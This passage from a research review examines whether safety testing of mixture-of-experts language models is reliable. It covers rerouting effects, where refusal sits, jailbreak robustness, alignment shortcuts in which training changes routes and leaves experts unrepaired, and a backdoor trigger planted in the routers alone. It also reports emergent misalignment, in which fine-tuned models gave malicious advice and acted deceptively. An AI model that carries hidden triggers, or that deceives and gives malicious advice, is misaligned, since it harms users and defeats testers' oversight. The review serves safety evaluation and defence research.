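For 24 of the questions, they ran 32 combinations of replacements per question, half pairs and half triples. They also measured each replacement separately and checked how well the sum of the individual results predicted the result of each combination.

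| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a combination's effect | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average error of the summed single effects | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| Five most influential combinations found by the sum | 69.2% | 76.7% |
| Effect of the sum's five choices, relative to the true top five | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| Combinations that changed the experts in at least one other layer | 91.5% | 83.5% |

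Adding up the single-test results found more of the top five combinations than random selection, which would find only 15.6 per cent of them. The combinations it wrongly selected were also often nearly as influential as the ones it missed. But the error was large, at about 45 per cent of the average effect size in Qwen3.6 and 23 per cent in Gemma4. Each single test already included any rerouting caused by that replacement alone, so the errors come from how replacements combine.

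To find out how much rerouting contributes, Xu and colleagues tested gradient predictions, which estimate the effect of a change from the slope of the model's response, without running the changed model. Their version uses the slope and its rate of change at five points between the original expert's output and the replacement's. Its average error was 0.0553 in Qwen3.6 and 0.1215 in Gemma4. They then reran the same combinations but forced the later layers to keep their original experts, letting only the experts' weights change. The errors fell by about 99 per cent in both models, to 0.0002 and 0.0014.

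Using twenty points instead of five barely reduced the error under normal routing. In the example with experts A and B, the answer's score drops by 3 at the switch but is flat on either side of it. The slope is zero at every measured point, so measuring more points does not reveal the drop.

When the later experts were held fixed, the combinations kept 91.2 per cent of their average effect in Qwen3.6 and 92.8 per cent in Gemma4. Rerouting therefore does not account for most of the average effect, although it accounts for nearly all the unpredictability.

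Rerouting can greatly change the effect of any one combination. Letting the later layers choose experts freely changed a combination's effect by 0.058 on average in Qwen3.6, more than half the average effect, and by 0.123 in Gemma4, nearly a third. The average size hardly moved because rerouting strengthened some effects and weakened others. Xu and colleagues warn against reading the figures to mean that rerouting contributes only about 9 per cent of each effect in Qwen3.6 and 7 per cent in Gemma4.

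The run with fixed experts tested gradient predictions, not sums of single effects. Its result suggests that the sums also fail because of rerouting, but smooth interactions between the replacements could cause some of the error in the sums.

Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates which experts would take over in later layers. It identified 79.2 per cent of the top five combinations in Qwen3.6 and 83.3 per cent in Gemma4, without using the measured effects of single experts. It is not yet a practical shortcut, because preparing it for one prompt took over a minute, while running all 32 combinations directly took about two seconds.

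Testing every combination of replacements takes much longer than testing each replacement alone. Each of the three layers had 48 possible replacements, which makes 144 single tests but 117,504 tests of pairs and triples. At the measured speed, the pairs and triples would take more than two hours for one token of one prompt, and that covers only three of the model's forty layers.

The effects were also modest. A change of 0.108 shifts the odds between two answers by about 11 per cent, and a change of 0.401 by about 49 per cent. Xu and colleagues measured these scores at a single position and did not check whether the model wrote anything different afterwards.

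Their main results also come from high-precision arithmetic, whereas companies usually serve models at lower precision. In earlier low-precision measurements on the MMLU-Pro questions, their predictor beat the gradient method by only 6 per cent in Qwen3.6 and 14 per cent in Gemma4, compared with 60 and 47 per cent at high precision.

The largest gap for this report is the lack of a comparison with a dense model. Researchers could swap groups of neurons in a dense network and check whether adding up the effects of single swaps predicts the effects of combined swaps any better than it does for experts. Until someone does this, it will remain unknown how much of the problem is specific to experts.

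### Whether heavily used experts matter more

A tester who cannot try every combination might focus on the experts that look most important. Developers who prune experts to save memory already rank them by statistics such as how often the router selects them. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such rankings predict the effect of removing an expert.

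Researchers examined four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the average weight it gives that expert, the typical size of the expert's activity, and how much that activity varies. They tested each statistic on five layers of each of three models, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 comparisons. In each comparison, they removed the highest-ranked active expert at each of 200 tokens of encyclopedia text and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked active expert.

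If a statistic identified the important experts, removing the highest-ranked expert should do more damage than removing another. This did not happen reliably for any statistic in any layer of any model. The largest average difference was less than 0.23 standard deviations, and the direction varied from layer to layer. Each comparison used 200 tokens and could have missed small effects, but these would hardly help a tester choose which experts to examine.

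As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them for the token being processed. This ranking did predict the damage in one layer, OLMoE's last, with a difference of 0.231 standard deviations. They treat this as proof that their method can detect a real effect.

The evidence is less clear than that. One of the 60 comparisons reached 0.222, and the researchers discounted it because a second, rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.036. For the control, the same test gave 0.019, which is also above the threshold of 0.01 they set for it after correcting for multiple comparisons. In any case, a tester could not use the token-specific weight to choose experts in advance, because the router computes it only when the token arrives.

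The finding concerns individual tokens, so a usage statistic might still help a developer decide which experts to prune from a whole model, especially if further training repairs the damage. But it offers little help in predicting how the model will behave on a particular input, which is what a safety tester needs to know.

### How an average can hide a tail

Pruning may succeed for the simpler reason that, in many layers, removing experts does little harm on average, whichever experts a developer picks. Engmann and colleagues removed the seven highest-weighted of OLMoE's eight active experts, one layer at a time. In each of the five layers they tested in the first two-thirds of the network, the loss rose by less than 0.083 nats on average. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct next token, so a rise of 0.083 nats means that this probability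 typically falls by about 8 per cent.

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *MoE Lens* for DeepSeekMoE, which runs two shared and six routed experts per layer. Keeping only the highest-weighted routed expert raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 5 per cent. The hidden state with one routed expert was also very similar to the hidden state with all six. But both contain the same vector from before the expert layer, which makes them look more alike than the experts' own contributions are. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude from the averages that developers could run fewer experts with little loss.

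The last layer of OLMoE shows what such averages can leave out. Engmann and colleagues measured the effect of removing seven of the eight active experts there on 500 tokens:

| Rise in loss, OLMoE's last layer | Nats | Factor by which the correct token's probability falls |
|---|---|---|
| Median | under 0.02 | under 1.02 |
| Mean | 0.431 | 1.5 |
| 95th percentile | 2.633 | 14 |

The probability of the correct continuation hardly changed for most tokens, but for about one token in twenty it fell to a fourteenth or less. The median therefore makes seven of the eight experts look dispensable, while the mean makes the damage look moderate.

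In a hypothetical case, loss is unchanged on 85 of every 100 tokens and rises by 2.9 nats on each of the other 15. The median rise is zero and the mean is 0.435 nats. The mean would be the same if loss rose by 0.435 nats on every token, but that would be a general decline in quality, whereas the first case is a severe failure on particular inputs. A tester needs to know which has occurred.

Removing seven of eight experts is drastic, and nothing like it happens in ordinary use. Silencing most of a dense layer would presumably also hurt some tokens far more than others, but Engmann and colleagues did not compare the two.

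Changing which experts run, but not how many, is a gentler intervention that also produces a tail. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* using Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older Alibaba model that selects 8 of 128 experts per layer. They had the model solve hard mathematics problems. For each token of a correct solution, they randomly sampled 32 alternative sets of experts in the last layer from the 32 highest-scoring experts, favouring those with higher scores. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to the actual next token with each set.

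| Average probability across the alternative sets | Share of tokens | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best set tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Between 50% and 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or lower | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The best set beat the router's choice by about 3 percentage points on average across all tokens. Nearly all of that gap came from the minority of tokens the model was unsure about, and the gap reached 20.4 points for the least certain group. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, where the gaps for the least certain tokens were 11.8, 24.9 and 20.8 points.

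Part of each gap comes from hindsight, because picking the best of 33 sets after seeing the right token would show an improvement even if the sets differed only at random. A better test is how often the router's own choice ranked among the best ten sets. On the least certain tokens, it did so 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.3 per cent by chance. The router had therefore learned little about which of these plausible sets would work best.

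Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training, which scores only the set of experts that ran and gives no direct information about the alternatives. To check this, they retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters. This changed how often Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b solved competition problems when allowed several attempts, so the router could learn to choose at least some of the better sets.

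The choice of experts matters most on tokens where the model is uncertain. These tokens may be few, but they can change the direction of a long answer. Swapping experts on ordinary text and averaging the results would hide this effect and make the choice seem almost irrelevant.

### Removing a group of experts

Experts that run together often do overlapping work. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) examined this overlap in six models by comparing experts that the router selected with rivals it passed over. The selected experts accounted for more of what the other experts had left unexplained, but in all 39 comparisons this advantage was smaller when measured alongside the experts that actually ran with them. An expert measured apart from the experts it usually runs with can therefore look more distinctive than it is.

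Overlap between experts can also make removing one look harmless. Suppose either of two experts can supply a fact. A tester who removes them one at a time sees no effect, because the remaining expert still supplies the fact, but the model loses it when both are removed.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, removed groups of experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. To choose each group, they asked the model the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages and looked for questions it answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. They selected the experts that the router had weighted more heavily when the answer was right, leaving out those that were prominent across many questions. They selected an average of about 20 experts per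 question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of roughly 6,000 in each model.

| Experts switched off together | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| A random group of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

A very small group of experts can thus be essential for one fact and nearly irrelevant to another. Random testing would probably not find such a group, since there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 20 of GLM-4.5-Air's 5,760 experts. The method found these groups because the researchers already knew which fact to look for and could compare examples of success and failure.

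Bandarkar and colleagues never removed the experts one by one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group's effect is larger than the sum of its members' effects. It also covers only facts that the model recalled unreliably. When the model had answered correctly in more than 80 per cent of languages, removing the experts worked much less well, perhaps because the model stores such facts more redundantly.

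After the removal, 3.9 per cent of answers in GLM-4.5-Air and 3.4 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B went from wrong to right, though about 2 per cent change between repeated runs anyway. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute this to rerouting, in which the model reaches the fact through other experts. They suggest that rerouting also kept some answers correct, which would hide the importance of the removed experts. This is plausible, but removing random groups of experts corrected almost as many answers, so the gains may only show that any disturbance can change answers the model was unsure of.

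Blocking one expert sometimes has almost the same effect as blocking a whole group. In the small models that Ternovtsii and Bilak built from very simple experts, blocking one expert for time words lowered the probability of those words by 33.7 per cent. Blocking it together with its 99 nearest neighbours lowered the probability by 33.4 per cent, so the neighbours contributed practically nothing. The tester could know this only after blocking the group.

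Dense models such as GPT-2 can also have backup parts. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that certain attention components in GPT-2 take over a task when the components that normally perform it are removed. Removing a single part can therefore give misleading results in both dense and mixture-of-experts models. With a router, the removal can also change which other parts run.

### What the number of routes shows

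OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer, which allows about 4.4 billion different sets. Over its 16 layers, that gives about 10¹⁵⁴ possible routes. No one could test more than a tiny fraction of them, but this does not prove that any untested route leads to dangerous behaviour.

The number of possible routes does not by itself support that conclusion, because most of them never occur. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) counted the routes in a small model with 0.9 billion parameters, 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. Even if we count only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, there are about 10²⁹ possible routes, far more than the number of tokens in any training run. They observed 6,263,708 different routes in a sample of 7.18 million tokens.

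That is a tiny share of the possible routes, but nearly one route per token. The two totals imply that at least 74 per cent of the tokens took a route that no other token in the sample took. A larger sample would surely have turned up many more routes, so the count is a poor guide to how many the model would eventually use.

Both facts weaken the argument from numbers. If most tokens take a route that is new to the sample and the model still predicts text normally, new routes are common and not a sign of trouble. A tester who flagged every new route would flag most of the text the model processes.

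Gu and colleagues also trained a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router. Early in training they identified the 500 most common routes, and from then on they allowed only those. The restricted model averaged 48.9 per cent on eight benchmarks, and the unrestricted one 48.7 per cent. With only ten routes allowed, the average fell to 46.2 per cent. Much of the variety in routes therefore seems to make little difference to ordinary benchmark scores. However, these are averages for a weak model, and they could hide a tail like the one that appeared in OLMoE.

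Small changes to a token's normal route are usually harmless, but very large ones severely damage the model's performance. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the experts at random in every layer of the standard model, its perplexity rose more than fiftyfold. Yoon and colleagues changed the route in one layer at a time, using only experts that the router already scored highly, and for most tokens these alternatives worked about as well as the original. Ordinary text does not cause changes as large as those in the shuffling experiment.

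The effect of a different route also depends on whether the model has shared experts. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares layers with and without them. The output of layers with shared experts varied less when different routed experts ran. Kimi K3 has two shared experts per layer and OLMoE has none, so a change of route may matter less in K3 than we would expect from its enormous number of possible expert combinations.

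Dense networks have the same gap between possible and actual patterns. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) studies networks in which each neuron is either active or silent for a given input. The greatest possible number of patterns grows exponentially with depth. Before training, however, the average number is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the input's dimension, regardless of depth. For a network with 1,000 neurons and a two-dimensional input, that limit is about a million patterns, out of a conceivable 10³⁰¹. In the paper's experiments, the limit continued to hold during training.

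The hidden states of a language model have thousands of dimensions, so the same formula gives an enormous limit, which does not show that the actual count is small. But the result does show that the exponential number of possible patterns is a poor guide to how many a network uses, with or without a router.

Routes also carry information, because similar tokens tend to share parts of their routes. Ye and colleagues followed about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and recorded the highest-scoring expert in each layer. Tokens that shared all nine experts often had related meanings in different languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon took visibly different routes depending on whether it marked a type in Python code, introduced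 what came next, or separated hours from minutes.

Single experts respond to unrelated things, so a token's route, the sequence of experts it passes through, may describe how the model processes it better than any one expert does. Much of the evidence for exact routes consists of examples, though. For their numerical test, Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by the part of the hidden state that the router reads, which is related to the route but not the same. Ten tokens sampled from such a group included about four distinct tokens. In groups based on the rest of the hidden state, nearly all ten were repeats of one token.

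These results are consistent with those of Gu and colleagues because the two groups counted different things. A route through all 24 layers is nearly unique to one token in one context, while many tokens with related meanings can share a route through nine middle layers. A tester could therefore sample families of similar routes rather than exact routes. But two tokens in the same family can still fall on opposite sides of a cut-off in some other layer, so a test of one would miss what the model does with the other.

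## How safety training and later fine-tuning act on experts and routers

A model that has only learned to predict text will often continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers then teach it to refuse such requests by training it on examples of good answers or on ratings of its own answers. In a mixture-of-experts model, this training can change the experts, the routers, the attention layers that all tokens share, or any combination of these. If refusal depends on a few experts, it could fail when the router stops selecting them for an unrelated reason.

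### Where refusal sits

*SAFEX* (2025) makes a strong case that refusal is concentrated in a few experts. The researchers drew repeated samples of prompts, listed the experts that ran most often in each, and kept those on every list. From these they picked a small group that they believed controlled refusals, and switched it off.

| Model | Experts switched off | Harmful requests refused before | Refused after |
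|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

A drop of about 20 points is large for so few experts. But Qwen3-30B-A3B still refused about three quarters as often without them, so most of its refusals do not depend on this group.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with random groups of the same size. The closest substitute comes from a version of the method without repeated sampling, which picked 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Switching those off lowered refusals by only 7 points, so the choice of experts seems to matter. But one alternative group isn't enough to tell how much damage switching off an arbitrary group would do.

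*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) examined one of the same models and concluded that the signal is subtle and distributed. Siddiky recorded which of Mixtral's 256 experts ran on 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts. Both groups used 216 experts about equally, while 22 were used more for the harmless prompts and 18 more for the harmful ones. A second measure, based on how strongly the router's parameters for each expert affect the model's prediction error, classed 245 experts as shared. Usage was most uneven in layers 8 to 15 of 32, but the error-based scores were highest in the last few layers.

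Siddiky then suppressed five experts chosen by each measure and compared the model's answers to 100 harmful prompts with and without the suppression. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 for the usage-based group and from 34 to 22 for the error-based group. With the usage-based group suppressed, the model stopped refusing 18 prompts but started refusing 8 others. With the error-based group suppressed, it stopped refusing 15 and started refusing 3. If suppression changed answers at random, a split at least as uneven as the first would occur about 8 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

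The unaltered model refused 24 prompts in one run and 34 in the other, a difference about as large as the change from suppression. Siddiky's work was a course project with thresholds set by eye, so it can't overturn the larger study. Its conclusion is still compatible with the *SAFEX* results, in which most refusals also remained.

Refusals fell in both studies, although *SAFEX* removed experts associated with harmful requests and Siddiky removed experts that leaned towards harmless prompts. Perhaps several groups of experts contribute to refusal, or almost any disturbance to the model reduces refusals. Only removing random groups of experts as a control could distinguish these explanations. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in three open-weight models that routing statistics do not reliably identify the experts that carry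 the refusal signal. This agrees with the earlier evidence that an expert's usage is a poor guide to its effect on the model's behaviour.

Refusal can also be concentrated in dense models, which have no separate experts. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that it depends largely on a single direction in the hidden state of these models.

### Comparisons with dense models

Whether a mixture-of-experts model refuses less reliably than a dense one depends on which dense model it is compared with. *SAFEX* tested models on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to make refusal less likely. Refusals fell by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. The researchers attribute the difference to the experts.

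Fang (2026), in the self-published paper *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), found the opposite when comparing the same mixture-of-experts model with the dense Qwen3-4B. One kind of jailbreak succeeded 6.9 per cent of the time against the mixture-of-experts model and 17.7 per cent of the time against the dense one. For another kind, the rates were 20.0 and 44.0 per cent.

Qwen3-32B has about as many total parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B but uses roughly ten times as many per token. Qwen3-4B has far fewer in total but uses a similar number per token. The mixture-of-experts model therefore looks less robust than a dense model of equal total size but more robust than one of equal active size. The jailbreaks also differed between the studies, and Fang's paper has not been peer-reviewed, so the contrast is suggestive at best. It does show that a claim about experts needs to state whether the researchers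 matched total or active size.

Fang also argues that refusal is stored in the router's choices and not in the experts. When Fang replaced the learned routes with random ones, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100 to 8.4 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the shuffling experiment by Gu and colleagues showed that random routes damage nearly everything a model does. A model that can barely write would stop producing refusals even if the experts stored them.

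### How training can change routes and leave experts unrepaired

Safety training can make a model refuse by changing its experts or by changing how the router weights them. Suppose two experts run for a jailbreak prompt. Expert A lowers the score for refusing by 2, and expert B raises it by 3. If the router gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38, the total is 0.62 × (−2) + 0.38 × 3 = −0.1, and the model complies. Training could change expert A so that it no longer lowers the score. It could also leave both experts unchanged and shift the weights to 0.5 each, which raises the total to +0.5 and makes the model refuse. In that case, the model will comply again if a differently worded prompt restores the old weights.

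Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call this an alignment shortcut. They looked for it in OLMoE by training the model to refuse three kinds of jailbreak, with all parameters free to change. They then recorded which experts the original model used as it read each prompt, and made the trained model use the same experts while reading but let it choose freely while answering. The table gives the share of responses that another language model judged harmless. RASA is the researchers' own training method.

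| Kind of jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| C | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

After ordinary training, the model looked almost perfect on these jailbreaks. With its old routes restored, it lost between half and three quarters of the improvement. The remaining improvement suggests that ordinary training also made the experts themselves somewhat safer, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Testing only the trained model's answers would not have shown how much of the improvement depended on the new routes.

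Liang and colleagues also found that ordinary training changed the distribution of expert choices five to nine times as much as RASA did. The experts they considered responsible for unsafe answers ran 15 to 18 per cent less often on jailbreaks. That reduction is too small for avoidance of those experts to explain most of the improvement. Other experts probably came to outweigh them, which is a second shortcut that Liang and colleagues describe.

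The drop under restored routes may also understate how much the experts improved. Experts and routers adapt to each other during training, so forcing old routes on retrained experts would hurt performance somewhat even if every expert had improved. This favours RASA in the comparison, because it trains experts on routes close to the original ones. Measuring how much the forced routes hurt ordinary abilities such as arithmetic would show how much of the drop comes from the mismatch between routes and experts.

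### The remedy and its costs

RASA, short for routing-aware safety alignment, alternates between training experts and training routers. It starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful purpose: a plain version that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. For each expert e, it computes

Δₑ = P(e runs | jailbreak version) − P(e runs | plain version).

The method first freezes the routers and trains only the experts with the highest Δ, about 10 to 15 per cent of each layer, to produce refusals. It then freezes the experts and trains the routers to treat the plain and jailbreak versions alike. This second step minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the average router probabilities for the two versions, averaged over all layers. Because the routers are frozen while the experts train, the method cannot change routes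 instead of repairing the experts.

To check whether they had picked the right experts, Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts in the trained OLMoE to their original parameters. The share of harmless responses fell from 100 to 31 per cent. When they restored the same number of random experts instead, it fell only to 92 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because RASA trains only the selected experts, and restoring an expert that never changed has no effect. In a more informative test, they copied only the repaired experts into the original model, keeping its routers, and the share of harmless responses rose from 10 to 74 per cent. The experts' new parameters can therefore account for most of the improvement without any change to the routers.

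A list of "safety experts" may reflect the selection rule as much as the model, which makes it harder to locate safety in particular layers. Between 86 and 96 per cent of the selected experts came from OLMoE's first four layers, whereas Siddiky's error-based measure pointed to the last layers of Mixtral. The average value of Δ was similar across all sixteen of OLMoE's layers, but the early layers dominated the selection because their routing varied more between batches of prompts.

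Training on one kind of jailbreak often did little to protect against the others. After RASA training on kind C, Qwen3-30B-A3B responded harmlessly to every test prompt of that kind, but to only 6 per cent of kind B and none of kind A. OLMoE became slightly worse on A and C after training on B alone. After training on all three kinds together, both models responded harmlessly to between 98 and 100 per cent of the prompts of each kind. A test limited to the attacks used in training would have given a perfect score to models that were still highly vulnerable to other attacks.

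RASA makes models less helpful. After the combined training, Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 24 per cent of harmless questions that merely sound sensitive, up from 5 per cent. Ordinary training raised refusals of such questions to between 50 and 97 per cent. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge mostly changed by less than 4 points under RASA.

Liang and colleagues also tested OLMoE against an attack designed with knowledge of RASA. The attack succeeded 12 per cent of the time against the model trained with RASA, compared with 60 per cent after ordinary training and 85 per cent against the original model. Attacks that adapted over several turns of conversation were harder to defend against. Even with an extended version of RASA, responses were harmless in only 45 to 55 per cent of these conversations.

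The restored-route results come from a model with 7 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues report that the shortcut also appears in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, but they lacked the computing power to test anything the size of DeepSeek's models. Reinforcement learning may complicate matters further, because the copy of the model that generates answers can use different experts from the copy trained on them.

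Researchers can't run the same test on a dense model because it has no routes to restore, but a dense model can still pass safety tests for shallow reasons. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training produced brittle defences with no router involved. The router adds another way for this to happen, which researchers can reverse and measure.

### A behaviour planted in the router

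Safety training may leave part of its effect in the routers. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2026 workshop paper, shows that training the routers alone can also add an unwanted behaviour. The paper's experiment froze all of OLMoE's experts and trained only its router parameters on contaminated data, which paired a trigger in the input with a target behaviour. OLMoE has 16 layers, 64 experts per layer and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so its routers contain about 2 million parameters, or 0.03 per cent of the model.

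After this training, the model produced the target behaviour on about 99.8 per cent of inputs with the trigger, and its accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same. In each layer, the researchers identified the expert that the trigger favoured most and disabled it. The rate fell to about 23 per cent, averaged over eight training runs with different random seeds. Disabling comparable experts as a control had little effect. Disabling one expert in layer 2 caused most of the drop.

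Tests of the experts would miss this because the contamination leaves them unchanged, so each one still returns the same output for any given hidden state. The contamination changes which hidden states reach each expert and how much weight its output receives. Tests of the whole model on clean inputs would also miss the behaviour, since the model performs as well as ever without the trigger.

Recording routes might not have helped much either. The researchers also found that the trigger already favoured the same route in a model trained without contaminated data, although that model's output did not depend on the route. Contamination made the output depend on it, presumably by changing the experts' weights or the choices in later layers. Someone who compared only which experts were selected could therefore have noticed nothing unusual.

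Comparing the router parameters with an earlier copy would at least show that someone had changed them, but it would not reveal the trigger.

The researchers planted this behaviour using data made for the purpose, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary training produces such triggers, or how often. Researchers have also planted triggers in dense models many times. If they froze a dense model's feed-forward layers and trained only its attention, tests of the feed-forward layers would likewise show no difference. The result is evidence against judging a whole model safe after testing only some of its parts, since such tests could leave out the routers.

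### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same kind of insecure code when the request gave a harmless educational purpose, so the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

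Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, a name that does not imply interaction between a model's experts. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that specialists surveyed before the discovery was published found it highly unexpected. It was therefore an unknown unknown, and a developer who tested only code quality would have missed it.

The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known figure of about 20 per cent comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. A tester with an unlucky choice of questions would have needed more samples to notice the same behaviour.

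In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment arises from overlapping features. A model stores more features than it has independent directions, so the features overlap. Training that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours in proportion to their similarity to it, and some of those neighbours may be harmful. This explanation doesn't depend on a router, so it applies to any model with overlapping features in its hidden states, including a mixture-of-experts model.

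OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the original example involves a dense model. Open-weight models provide clearer evidence that the effect occurs in dense models. Betley and colleagues also saw it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and Turner and colleagues have since produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

### Whether sparser models resist it

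Separate experts might limit the spread of such damage. Fine-tuning a dense model on code reaches all its feed-forward parameters, but if the same training mainly changes the experts that process code, the experts used for conversation should stay much as they were. However, the experts that Lasy and colleagues examined each handled several unrelated subjects, so changing one could easily affect more than code. Changes to the attention layers and routers could also have wider effects, because these serve every subject.

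*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* tested this by fine-tuning three open-weight models on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, then measuring misalignment with existing evaluations. Sparser models tended to show less misalignment, and the researchers suggest that developers could use sparsity to contain the effect. This is evidence against the idea that experts make unexpected behaviour worse.

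The three models, however, differ in much besides sparsity:

| Model | Experts run per token in each layer | Share of experts | Active parameters | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 12.9 billion | Mistral AI |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 3.6 billion | OpenAI |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.25% | 3.3 billion | Alibaba |

Ranking the three models by sparsity gives the same order as ranking them by active parameters, from most to fewest. The result would look the same if models that use more parameters per token were more prone to the effect. Mixtral is also more than a year older than the other two, and each company used its own safety training. With only three models, the correlation would come out negative about half the time even if sparsity made no difference. No dense model was fine-tuned, so the study only compares mixture-of-experts models with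 one another.

In the largest follow-up so far, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, dense and mixture-of-experts, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken safety a little. Each fine-tuned model then wrote three completions for each of 240 neutral opening phrases, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in score between the secure and insecure versions, and repeated the experiment with two random seeds.

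The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both seeds, and three others showed it with one.

| Model | Architecture | Total parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mixture of experts | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Mixture of experts | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
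| Qwen3-235B | Mixture of experts | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Mixture of experts | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

These results are evidence against the idea that sparsity protects a model. DeepSeek-V3.1 runs 8 of its 256 routed experts per layer, a smaller share than any model in the earlier study, and it showed the largest effect. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are equally sparse, but the larger model showed the effect with both seeds, while the chat version of the smaller model showed it with neither.

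Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. Across their 13 models, the effect correlated with total parameter count at 0.67 (p = 0.012). This calculation used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. They mention an earlier comparison in which small mixture-of-experts models were less vulnerable than dense ones, and suggest that this advantage disappears at larger sizes.

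Their data cannot fully separate the effect of size from that of architecture. Every open model they tested above 120 billion parameters has experts, and the largest dense one is Llama-3.1-70B. Averaged over both seeds, Llama's effect was about 1.5 points, larger than the 1.1 points of Qwen3-235B. Llama was excluded from the group with a consistent effect only because its results varied more between seeds. It also uses more parameters per token than any of the other open models, so comparing models by active rather than total parameters might lead to a different conclusion. The natural test would be to compare a large dense model with a large mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data, but few developers still build large dense models.

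The training data matter even more. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, whatever their architecture. This is partly expected, because bad medical advice resembles the evaluation's questions about harm. But it shows that a mixture-of-experts architecture does not prevent misalignment when the training data are more directly harmful.

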